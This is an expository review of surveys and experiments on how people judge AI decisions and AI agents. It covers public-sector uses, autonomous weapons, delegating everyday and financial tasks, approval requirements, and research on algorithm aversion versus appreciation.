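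Reminding people of human failings can change how they judge AI. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports on a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents rated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once with human recruiters and once with AI, in random order. People asked about human recruiters first worried less about discrimination by AI, and those asked about AI first worried more about discrimination by humans. Surveys that cover only AI may therefore record more resistance than a direct comparison would.

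### Error, explanation and appeal

The simplest explanation for this resistance is that people expect AI to make mistakes. But they may object at least as much to losing a reason they can understand and a person they can appeal to, both of which normally come with a human decision.

There is good evidence that people worry about AI errors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel. Errors were among the most common concerns, along with a lack of transparency and too much reliance on technology over professional judgement. The people with most reason to fear a mistake were often the most worried. Facial recognition in policing concerned 39% of the public, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Both groups were also more likely than the general public to worry about false accusations.

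But accuracy doesn't seem to be enough. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll, included a question about medical scans in which the AI was more accurate than the human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on the human alone, and a majority wanted both. Some of that majority may have wanted both because two readers can catch each other's mistakes. Concern about errors can't explain the 14%, unless they didn't believe the AI was more accurate.

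In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, 65% said the same of procedures for appealing AI decisions, and 61% said the same of information about how an AI had reached a decision about them. Appeals and information would be of little use to people who don't know that an AI is involved, and only 18% had heard of AI systems that assess eligibility for welfare benefits.

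These figures don't fully separate the two explanations. People want appeals partly because decisions can be wrong, so a respondent who asks for one may be thinking mainly about error. In the British government experiment, the warning about contestability also covered the difficulty of holding AI accountable for wrong decisions.

Explanations provide a better test, because a reason can be worth having even when the decision is correct. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they received clear reasons specific to their case. This was true of both human and machine decisions, and the reasons considerably narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between the two. Part of the apparent preference for humans therefore seems to be a preference for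 being told why. However, a good explanation might also persuade people that the decision was accurate, so the effect could still partly reflect concern about errors.

The evidence suggests that people care about getting reasons for a decision and being able to appeal it, as well as about accuracy, and that a more accurate system would not satisfy everyone. None of these studies varied an AI's error rate and the right of appeal separately, so they can't show whether accuracy or the right of appeal matters more.

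Some legal scholars think the public is right to want more than accuracy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that accuracy is necessary but insufficient when public agencies use AI, because a state's authority depends on governing through rules and reasons. By this argument, an agency that correctly refuses a claim still owes the claimant an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision. The paper would therefore require government uses of AI to provide reasons, public participation and review, as well as accuracy and efficiency.

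### Weapons

A person killed by an autonomous weapon cannot appeal, so any human control over the decision has to come before the strike. Americans support such control by large margins when pollsters ask about it as a principle. In a poll by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment, as Rocco reports in *New Poll*. In YouGov's survey, 57% said they definitely would not let AI choose military targets and fire weapons without oversight. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities in both parties favoured an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

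Not all of these questions are well designed. Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked, in a single question, whether the military should adopt safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Two-thirds said yes, 43% of them "definitely", but someone who feared only the surveillance would probably have given the same answer.

Many people who oppose deploying AI-controlled weapons still support researching them. In ITIF's polling memo *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% supported research without deployment and 13% opposed even research.

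Opinion shifts further when a question mentions other countries' weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When the question supposed that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. A fair number of people, then, oppose their country starting an arms race but would support it joining one that others had started.

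*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not involve lethal force: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt communications. The others were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

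The automatic defence system ranked last in every country. Removing the human from the decision also lowered support more when the AI used lethal force than when it did not. But the defence system's average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). In the other eight countries, people on average leaned slightly towards accepting a system that kills without human approval.

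This suggests that most people do not hold an absolute objection. Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether respondents agreed with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who agreed more strongly rated the defence system lower. But how beneficial people thought AI was for society predicted their rating about four times as strongly, and agreement with the statements hardly predicted support for military AI as a whole. The researchers note that an offensive weapon would probably have met more principled opposition than a defensive one.

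Support may also depend on how much of the decision a question seems to give the AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans opposed the military using AI "to select military targets" and 36% supported it, although the question did not rule out a human approving each strike. The nine-country survey used the wording "identify potential targets", which more clearly leaves room for a person to reject a target, and Americans on average rated that use above the midpoint.

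## When AI acts on a person's behalf

People who use an AI agent for their own affairs are usually the ones most affected by the result, whether it saves them an evening of comparing fares or books the wrong flight. They would hand over a good deal of work, but how much depends on the task, and researchers have only partly established why.

### Everyday life

Wheeler and colleagues wrote 45 short descriptions of tasks, five for each of nine areas of life. Each of their 289 respondents rated one randomly chosen task from every area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. Respondents imagined that an AI could do the whole task and said how much of the task they would want the AI to do: none (0), a little (1), a moderate amount (2), a lot (3) or all of it (4).

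| Area | Two of its five tasks | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels; making a packing list | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages; scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language; writing and debugging code | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes; checking for gas leaks | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions; tracking a budget | 2.07 |
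| Work | Preparing expense claims; reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Interpreting symptoms; keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories or articles; editing video | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

Only the larger gaps between the averages are meaningful. The standard deviation across all answers is about 1.3, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.15 on each average, so work, physical health and creative work are effectively tied. But travel and mental health are 0.89 apart, and 31.8% of respondents wanted AI to do none of the mental-health task they read about.

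Across all areas, 15% of answers were for full automation and 16% were for no automation. Opinion was more divided on personal finance, which had the third-highest share of people who wanted AI to do everything (17.0%) and the second-highest share who wanted it to do nothing (18.7%).

The high average for travel includes tasks that needn't involve spending money, such as packing lists, restaurant recommendations, commuting routes and lost luggage, so it doesn't mean people would let an agent buy a ticket unasked. The question was also about how much of the work the AI should do, so someone could answer "all of it" and still expect to approve the payment.

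When describing how the AI should do the task, a small minority said it should get their approval first. One wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Someone else wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then prove that it had done so, which is a request for a report afterwards, not for approval.

The answers also varied with the task. For scheduling appointments, 76.8% asked the AI to carry out the work. For emotional distress, 91.9% asked it to help or work alongside them, for example as "a sounding board". These percentages are approximate because tasks averaged fewer than 60 ratings each.

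The researchers used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with wanting to delegate a task to AI, holding the other factors constant. Trust in the AI to complete the task was the strongest predictor (b = 0.473). Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting the AI to do more of the task, by about half a point on average. Wanting AI to lead when working with a human (0.200), having used AI for the same task before (0.164) and expecting to save money (0.074) also predicted more delegation, while worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling predicted less (−0.077).

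The result for trust is less informative than it looks, because trusting an AI to complete a task is close to being willing to delegate it. Respondents also rated their trust after saying how much they would delegate, so some may have adjusted their trust ratings to fit their earlier answers.

Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the model controlled for the other factors (b = 0.003). Privacy may still matter a great deal, because someone who fears that an agent will leak her bank statements probably trusts it less, and the model would then include that effect under trust. Desired collaboration, as the paper calls it, made no measurable difference either (b = 0.012), but the question used to measure it was about how much collaboration the task would need. A traveller might want an agent to do nearly everything and still think it needs to ask which airports she prefers.

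The sample was small. All respondents had used AI, 62% viewed it positively, and 54% used a language model at least daily. The averages are therefore probably too high for Americans in general, and the 15% who chose full automation does not represent Americans as a whole.

The ranking of the areas is more reliable, because the same people rated all nine. If enthusiasm for AI raises someone's ratings for travel and mental health by half a point each, the gap between them stays the same. The ranking would be misleading only if enthusiasts differed from other people more in some areas than in others. That could happen if, for instance, people who avoid AI distrust it equally for travel and mental health.

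The tasks ranked quite differently by how much people would pay for them. The median price for a one-off service was $15 for a work task and $5 for a travel task. Perhaps people delegate a packing list so readily because little depends on it.

### Approval before acting

British pollsters have asked about approval more directly. In December 2025, 72% of UK adults told YouGov that they would not trust AI to act on their behalf without it. Cawley (2026), in *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI*, reported a later poll of 2,000 UK adults by the research company Censuswide. A Ukrainian news site summarised the figures in InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026):

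- 27% preferred an AI that prepares actions and waits for a person to approve them;
- 23% would let it do routine tasks but keep permission for more important steps;
- 34% would give it no control at all.

These three groups add up to the 84% in the headline, whom the article describes as unwilling to give agents significant control over their lives. That figure includes the 23% who would let an agent handle routine matters without asking, which is roughly how Muse and Dots work. InternetUA names no sponsor. It also does not give the question's wording, so it is hard to know what respondents took "control" to include.

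Some people also worry about being held responsible for what an agent does. In the same poll, 14% feared that using AI could get them into legal trouble. According to TechRadar's *You could be responsible for what your AI does*, many people would blame an agent's designer if the agent broke the law. Jonathan Armstrong, a lawyer quoted by InternetUA, expects the user to be liable in most cases, even when the agent does something the user didn't expect.

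The most detailed evidence on approval concerns money. In April 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, had the research company Yonder survey 5,026 adults from its online panel. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, each respondent read about three versions of an AI for one of five financial tasks. The first version only made recommendations. The second could also act, but asked permission each time. The third acted without approval, following rules the customer had set in advance, and told the customer afterwards. The table shows the share who would definitely or probably use each version.

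| Task | Recommends | Acts with permission each time | Acts alone within set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between one's own accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| All five tasks | 36% | 30% | 20% |

Support fell by six points when the AI could act with permission, and by another ten when it could act without asking. This fits the bounded-delegation view, though some of the decline may be due to question order. Everyone saw the versions from least to most autonomous, which may have encouraged people to rate each one lower than the last.

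However, 52% would not use even the version that only made recommendations. An approval step would do little to persuade them, because that version already left every decision to the user. Many saw no use for the product. Of all respondents, 45% could not identify a single benefit of using AI to manage their money. Support was higher among people who already used AI, but it declined similarly, from 48% to 40% to 28%.

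Permission seems to reassure people partly because it lets them catch mistakes. When the insurance AI only made recommendations, the share of people who expected it to reduce mistakes was 25 percentage points higher than the share who expected it to increase them. The gap shrank to 13 points when the AI acted with permission. When it acted alone, the share who expected more mistakes was 11 points higher.

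The survey also suggests that privacy matters more than the American regression implies. When respondents ranked up to three main barriers to using AI for their finances, 59% included distrust of what it would do with their data, more than chose any other barrier. Asking people for their reasons can evidently lead to a different conclusion than inferring those reasons from a pattern of answers.

How willing people appear also depends on which financial tasks a survey includes. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that few of the same people would let AI move their savings or trade investments.

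### Paid work

An AI agent at work acts partly for the employee and partly for the employer. It can take over an employee's tedious tasks, but it can also make it easier for the employer to do without her. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a study of 844 tasks that Americans do on computers. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated tasks they knew from their own jobs. They first spoke aloud about their work. Before rating a task, they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

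The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. Few tasks drew strong views on average, with about 7% averaging 4 or more and about 6% averaging 2 or less. When workers were at least moderately in favour of automating a task, the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69%), and 47% said the task was repetitive.

The researchers also used a five-level Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a task depends on a person:

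- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own;
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input;
- H3: agent and human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone;
- H4: the agent requires human input to complete the task;
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

H3 was the level workers chose most often in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5.

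A panel of 52 AI experts then rated the tasks on the same scale. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the remaining quarter. The experts thought an AI agent could handle most of the rated tasks of computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents entirely by itself.

Shao and colleagues take the gap as a sign of friction to come, because workers generally prefer more human agency. But workers rated how much collaboration the task would need to be done effectively. A proofreader who chose H4 may have been predicting that the AI would miss errors, and might be happy to let it work alone if it didn't. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the mismatch with workers is probably noise. The experts' ratings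 describe the agents of early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. The gap may now be wider, unless workers have revised their ratings as well.

Workers' answers about how much they wanted AI to do are better evidence of their wishes. They wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and of tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). Their wishes were only weakly correlated with what experts thought AI could do (0.17). In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating 17.1% of tasks. Several were glad to have AI's help with administration but did not want it to do the creative work itself.

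In their spoken answers about how they imagined using AI, however, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of those workers, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared being replaced and 16% objected to its lack of human qualities such as a personal touch. Better software would seem to address the doubts about accuracy and reliability but not the other objections.

### What people have already handed over

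The surveys so far are mostly about products that respondents had to imagine. EY (2026) published figures on actual use in March, when 16% said they had recently let AI act alone. In EY's full report, 10% had an agent buy products for them, 11% let AI refill a shopping cart and pay, 11% let it manage their finances and carry out banking tasks, and 9% had used a self-driving car or taxi.

A passenger in a driverless taxi has let AI act without approval but hasn't given an agent access to her email or bank account. The four percentages add up to 41, so if they are the main uses behind the 16%, people in that group reported two or three of them on average. The survey took place at least six months before Muse and Dots went on sale. Some respondents may have counted older services, such as a supermarket's repeat order or a banking app that moves spare change into savings.

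The FCA survey gives reason to suspect this. It found that 16% of British consumers used AI for at least one personal-finance task. Of those, 14% had given it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software, which an AI would presumably need to do their banking unaided. That is about 2% of all consumers, compared with 11% in EY's survey. Part of the gap must come from geography, because EY's figure is an average across 23 markets, weighted equally regardless of population. The gap is still large for surveys published within months of each other.

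For each of ten situations, EY also asked people to choose between an AI that acts alone, an AI that assists and no AI. Seven of the situations are shown here.

| Situation | AI acts alone | AI assists | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redeeming loyalty offers or discounts | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Resolving customer service or billing issues | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Home security | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Shopping online for household items | 19% | 46% | 36% |
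| Navigating a motor vehicle | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| Attending online meetings as the user's avatar | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| Making financial investment decisions | 14% | 53% | 33% |

An assistant was more popular than an AI acting alone for all ten tasks. But the share who would let AI act alone was two and a half times as high for discounts as for investments, so a single question about "autonomous AI" hides large differences between tasks. For example, 14% of British respondents in EY (2026) would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous, agent-led systems. Someone who wouldn't be might still be glad to have an AI apply a discount at the checkout.

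Current use may also be a poor guide to what people want, although EY expects behaviour to show where delegation will spread next. Shao and colleagues compared their results with records of how people used the chatbot Claude around the end of 2024. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use.

### What makes a task easy to hand over

People seem more willing to delegate a task when it has little personal meaning, follows a routine procedure and has mistakes that are easy to reverse. Researchers have measured the effect of personal meaning directly, but they have only partly measured the effect of routine and have hardly measured the effect of reversibility.

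Personal meaning has the best support. American workers wanted less automation of work they enjoyed, and Wheeler's respondents delegated less when they feared a loss of fulfilment. The effect in Wheeler's study was small, however, and a task's importance to a person's identity or long-term well-being made no difference once the model allowed for the other factors. People may want to keep the experience of doing something, such as choosing a present, whatever its consequences. In a British shopping survey covered by Asian Trader, people willing to let AI buy things for them set an average limit of about £200, and "boring" purchases such as groceries appealed most. But 40% of respondents thought leaving gifts to an agent was "too impersonal", though 42% had used AI to find ideas for a partner's gift.

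The evidence about routine tasks is more indirect. Workers often named repetitiveness as a reason to automate a task, and they associated the tasks that most needed a person with communication between people. Wheeler and colleagues describe scheduling and translation as procedural, and respondents often asked the AI to do both itself. But nobody rated how procedural each of the 45 tasks was, and the researchers chose the tasks to cover common activities rather than to compare such properties.

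None of these studies measured whether a mistake would be easy to reverse. EY's results are consistent with reversibility mattering, since a bad investment can cost far more than a missed discount. But the two tasks also differ in the sums involved and in how much judgement they require.

The FCA's figures offer a slightly better test of whether people insist on approval more for actions that are harder to undo, because moving money between one's own accounts is about the easiest of the five financial tasks to undo. It was the least popular task even when the AI only gave advice, so fear of what the AI might do alone can't be the main reason for its low support. When the AI no longer needed permission, support fell by about a quarter for moving money (from 21% to 16%) and by about two-fifths for insurance (from 39% to 24%). This is consistent with people caring about whether an action can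 be undone, but it could also be that the few people who would let an AI watch their bank balance were keener on AI to begin with. An experiment could separate these explanations by offering people the same agent with the same budget and varying only whether the tickets it buys are refundable.

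## Whether people object to autonomy or to poor performance

A traveller who insists on approving every ticket may fear that her AI agent will book the wrong flight, or she may want to make the decision herself even if the agent would get it right. A pollster would record the same answer in both cases, but her motive affects whether that answer is likely to change. If she fears mistakes, she will probably stop insisting on approval once agents rarely make them, but a more accurate agent will make little difference if she wants to decide for herself.

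An ideal experiment would separately vary an agent's accuracy and its freedom to act. Psychologists have mostly studied the simpler question of whether people will rely on an algorithm's forecast or estimate. They have found both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, partly because some asked participants to hand over a decision to the algorithm, while others only gave them its advice.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

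Statistical formulas have outperformed human forecasters in most comparisons since the 1950s, yet people often prefer the human. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether one reason is that people forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's.

In their first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business-school admissions officer. They had to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Before the main task, chance put each participant in one of four groups:

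- some saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants, along with the true results;
- some made their own predictions for 15 applicants and saw the true results;
- some did both;
- some did neither.

Everyone then made a single choice to be paid for either all ten of their own next predictions or all ten of the model's. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But people who had seen it make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, apparently because they had seen it make mistakes. Across the paper's five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human make predictions. Most of them (83%) saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

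The effect also appeared when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so pride in their own judgment can't fully explain it. However, they seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves.

Two other experiments asked people to guess how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Humans made nearly twice as much error as the model on this task. In the larger experiment, with 1,036 participants, average confidence in the model was 3.75 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 3.34 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in human predictions hardly differed between people who had seen none (2.92) and people who had seen only their own (2.78). People who had seen no predictions also expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, far more than the 6 it did.

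These results suggest that people objected to evidence of the model's errors, which they judged by a harsher standard than their own, rather than to giving up control as such. When they knew nothing about the model's performance, most were willing to let it make every prediction.

But beliefs about accuracy do not fully explain whether people choose to rely on a model. In the larger airline experiment, among participants who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Participants also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this might expect a machine, unlike a person, to keep making the same errors. That expectation fits a fixed formula better than an AI system that its developers regularly update.

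The all-or-nothing choice also makes the results hard to interpret. A participant who had seen the model make a bad prediction knew she could not correct the next one, so she may have been reacting to the error, to her inability to fix it, or to both.

### A little control goes a long way

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey removed that restriction in their next paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose between using the model and relying only on themselves for 20 predictions, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned how far each participant could change the model's predictions if they chose it.

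| What participants could change if they chose the model | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20 predictions, by any amount | 73% | not tested |
| Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

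Letting people change the predictions at all had a large effect, but how much they could change them made no detectable difference. A wish to correct errors doesn't easily explain this, since adjusting by two percentiles does very little for a model that is typically wrong by 17.5. People also changed the predictions by less than they were allowed to. Those who could adjust by ten percentiles changed them by five on average, and those who could adjust by two changed them by 1.33. People seem to have wanted some say in the result, even a small one.

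A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether this willingness would last after people had used the model. Participants who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm for a second round after learning how they had done. They were about as satisfied with a tight limit on their adjustments as with no limit.

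The finding also applies to help from humans. In a supplementary experiment, people preferred using another person's predictions when they could modify them. Dietvorst and colleagues think participants expected both the algorithm and the other person to make mistakes. If so, people may want control over any helper they expect to make mistakes, and a traveller might want the same control over a human travel agent.

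It is also unclear how this would apply to an AI agent. People can adjust a prediction by two percentiles, but an agent either buys a ticket or doesn't. The nearest equivalent might be an agent that lets a traveller choose her seat but not stop the purchase. If people were content with that, companies could win their trust by offering control over details while making the important decisions themselves.

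### Taking advice from an algorithm

People who keep the final say often prefer the algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had participants make an estimate, gave them a piece of advice and let them revise their answer. Everyone within an experiment received the same advice on each question. Only the label changed, so that some people thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

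weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight on advice of 0 means that a person ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice was 163 pounds (he weighed 164). The average weight on advice was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other participants. Someone who first guessed 180 pounds would have moved to about 172 in the first case and 175 in the second.

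The pattern also held for tasks in which taste matters more. When 215 people predicted how songs would rank in the charts, the average weight they gave to advice was 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people. When 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable someone would find a possible date, the averages were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues then asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they expected participants to rely more on advice from people. In another experiment, 39 of 52 participants chose advice from the algorithm over advice from another person.

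Appreciation of algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National-security professionals who made forecasts for a living also relied less on the algorithm than ordinary participants did, which reduced their accuracy.

The early experiments differed in more than whether the algorithm advised or decided, so they don't quite show that people welcome algorithms as advisers and reject them as decision-makers. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in most of the experiments they compared it with other people rather than with themselves. Logg and colleagues also point out that researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, even though its participants chose the model more often than the human until they saw the model perform.

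### When AI does the job better

A much larger body of evidence shows that better performance is often not enough. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the meta-analysis behind Jackson Lu's rule about capability and personal treatment, pooled 442 effect sizes from studies with 82,078 participants. On average, people favored AI (d = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not seem to need personal treatment, and favored humans (d = −0.50) otherwise.

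MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when a painting was made. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films because those tasks seem personal, even though AI does at least as well as people at both.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the two conditions. These are the averages after the researchers removed eight outliers:

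| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than a human | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

In impersonal tasks, the difference between less capable and more capable AI is 0.74, close to a large effect. In personal tasks, there is almost no difference, and it is slightly in the opposite direction. Improving AI's abilities might therefore greatly increase its acceptance in sales forecasting but barely change it in therapy.

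Whether better performance could answer that objection depends largely on what counts as performance. A patient who wants a doctor to consider her circumstances may believe that a standard diagnosis is more likely to be wrong for her. If so, she is worried about accuracy in her own case, and a more attentive AI might reassure her. Someone who wants another person to care about her would be harder to persuade.

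The rule also doesn't distinguish advice from action, since the experiments included both algorithms that made recommendations and machines that acted. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting, and participants might have rated it differently. Results also varied widely around the averages. Even for impersonal tasks where AI seemed more capable, a new study would have an 80% chance of a result between −0.14 and +0.67 under the researchers' model, where negative values in that range mean a mild preference for humans. The pooled articles date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot based on a large language model.

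### Advice compared with action

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) addresses autonomy more directly because it records whether the AI in each experiment had an advisory role, giving advice that a person could ignore, or a performative role, carrying out the action with little or no human intervention. It covers 287 comparisons between an AI and a human doing the same job, drawn from 136 studies with 119,358 participants. On average, participants slightly preferred humans (d = −0.150), although individual comparisons ranged from −2.04 to +1.53.

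They then used a regression to estimate how much each of 22 features of the AI, the task, the participants and the study changed this comparison, holding the others constant. The table shows six of these features.

| Feature | Estimated change in d | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts instead of advising | −0.335 | Yes |
| AI is presented as more capable than humans | +0.475 | Yes |
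| Task calls for moral judgment, such as sentencing or hiring | −0.204 | Yes |
| Task involves sensitive personal data | −0.228 | Yes |
| AI's results are reliable, with few errors | −0.078 | No |
| User is highly involved during the service | +0.048 | No |

The first row is the best evidence so far that people object to autonomy itself. Between two AIs of equal capability, people were less accepting of the one that acted. A general dislike of delegating would not explain this, because each comparison is with a human in the same role, and the gap between human and AI was wider when they acted than when they advised. Li and colleagues' estimate implies that, about 59 times in 100, a randomly chosen response to an advisory AI would be more favourable than one to an AI that acts.

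Performance mattered at least as much. Adding the coefficients gives a rough idea of how the two forces compare:

AI that acts and is more capable: −0.335 + 0.475 = +0.140

The same AI in a moral task: +0.140 − 0.204 = −0.064

On these figures, superior ability more than offsets the penalty for acting, unless the task involves a moral judgment. If the task involved sensitive personal data instead, the effect would be similar, with a total of −0.088.

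The totals are changes from a starting point, which is an AI that only advises and that the study did not present as better than a human. A total of +0.140 means that people would respond somewhat more favourably to the AI that acts than to that adviser, when each is compared with a human in the same role. It does not show whether they would prefer the AI to a human, but a simpler version of the regression, which includes only features of the AI, allows an estimate. In that version, the advisory AI starts at −0.103, acting changes this by −0.216 and superior capability by +0.306, for a total of −0.013. People would then be almost indifferent between the AI and a human.

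The sum is only an illustration. It assumes that the effects add up, so that extra capability matters equally whether an AI advises or acts, which may well be false. A traveller might care little whether an agent that lists flights is better at it than she is, but insist that it be better before she lets it buy one. Only 21 of the 287 effect sizes came from settings where people saw the AI as more capable, and most of the others gave no indication either way. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the margin of error is about 0.27 on +0.140 and about 0.32 on −0.064, so either total could easily have the opposite sign.

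Because the comparison is between groups of studies, the AIs that acted may also have differed from those that advised in ways the researchers did not record. Most of the studies also predate today's agents. Their participants responded to descriptions of algorithms that chose investments or assessed defendants, and few could have been imagining a program that reads their email and spends their money.

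Being better than a human clearly helped an AI, but making few errors did not, which is odd if people mainly fear mistakes. Li and colleagues had anticipated that reliability might either help or hurt, since people may assume that a consistent machine's errors are systematic but imagine that a human might get everything right. The AI's role and capability also made more difference in consumer settings than in professional ones, which suggests that the trade-off matters most for products such as Muse and Dots.

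*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), a still larger meta-analysis, pooled 943 effect sizes on how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms in roles that employees usually fill, such as serving coffee or recommending products. Customers tended to be more sceptical of the machines than of people, but they valued the machines' performance about as highly and were about as likely to choose them or buy from them. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found AI less acceptable in studies that measured behaviour than in those that measured attitudes, once other features were held constant. The difference may come from the situations studied, since a customer served coffee by a robot has still decided what to drink.

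### Involvement is not a veto

Involving people more did not make AI more acceptable to them, which is surprising if they want control. In Li and colleagues' regression, high involvement changed the effect size (d) by only 0.048, with a margin of error of about 0.18, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a modest harm.

Their explanation is that involving people can make them feel in control of something that acts for them, but can also make a labour-saving tool less useful. For example, few people would pay extra for a robot vacuum cleaner they had to steer.

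Another explanation is what the researchers measured. They defined involvement as how far users take part in or oversee the process, from supplying information to adjusting the system by hand. None of this necessarily lets the user stop an action. An agent could ask the traveller ten questions about airports, seats and prices, then buy a ticket without showing it to her. She would be highly involved but unable to veto the purchase. Another agent could ask her nothing, fill in the whole booking and wait for her to press a button, which would give her the final say with hardly any involvement.

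If people care about having a veto, its effect would show up mainly as a difference between AI roles, because a person can always ignore an advisory AI. Li and colleagues found a large difference between roles. Their results are quite consistent with polls in which people ask for the right to approve what AI does, and with the experiments in which a small power to adjust was enough. People seem to value being able to change the outcome, and they may be happy to skip the work that leads up to it.

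The advisory category has its own limitation, because a person advised by an AI both has the final say and does the remaining work. The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether people would respond to an agent that prepares a booking and waits for approval as they do to an adviser or as they do to an AI that acts. The written answers that Wheeler and colleagues collected suggest that some people would welcome such an agent, but an experiment would have to compare all three kinds to show how much an approval step reduces the penalty for acting.

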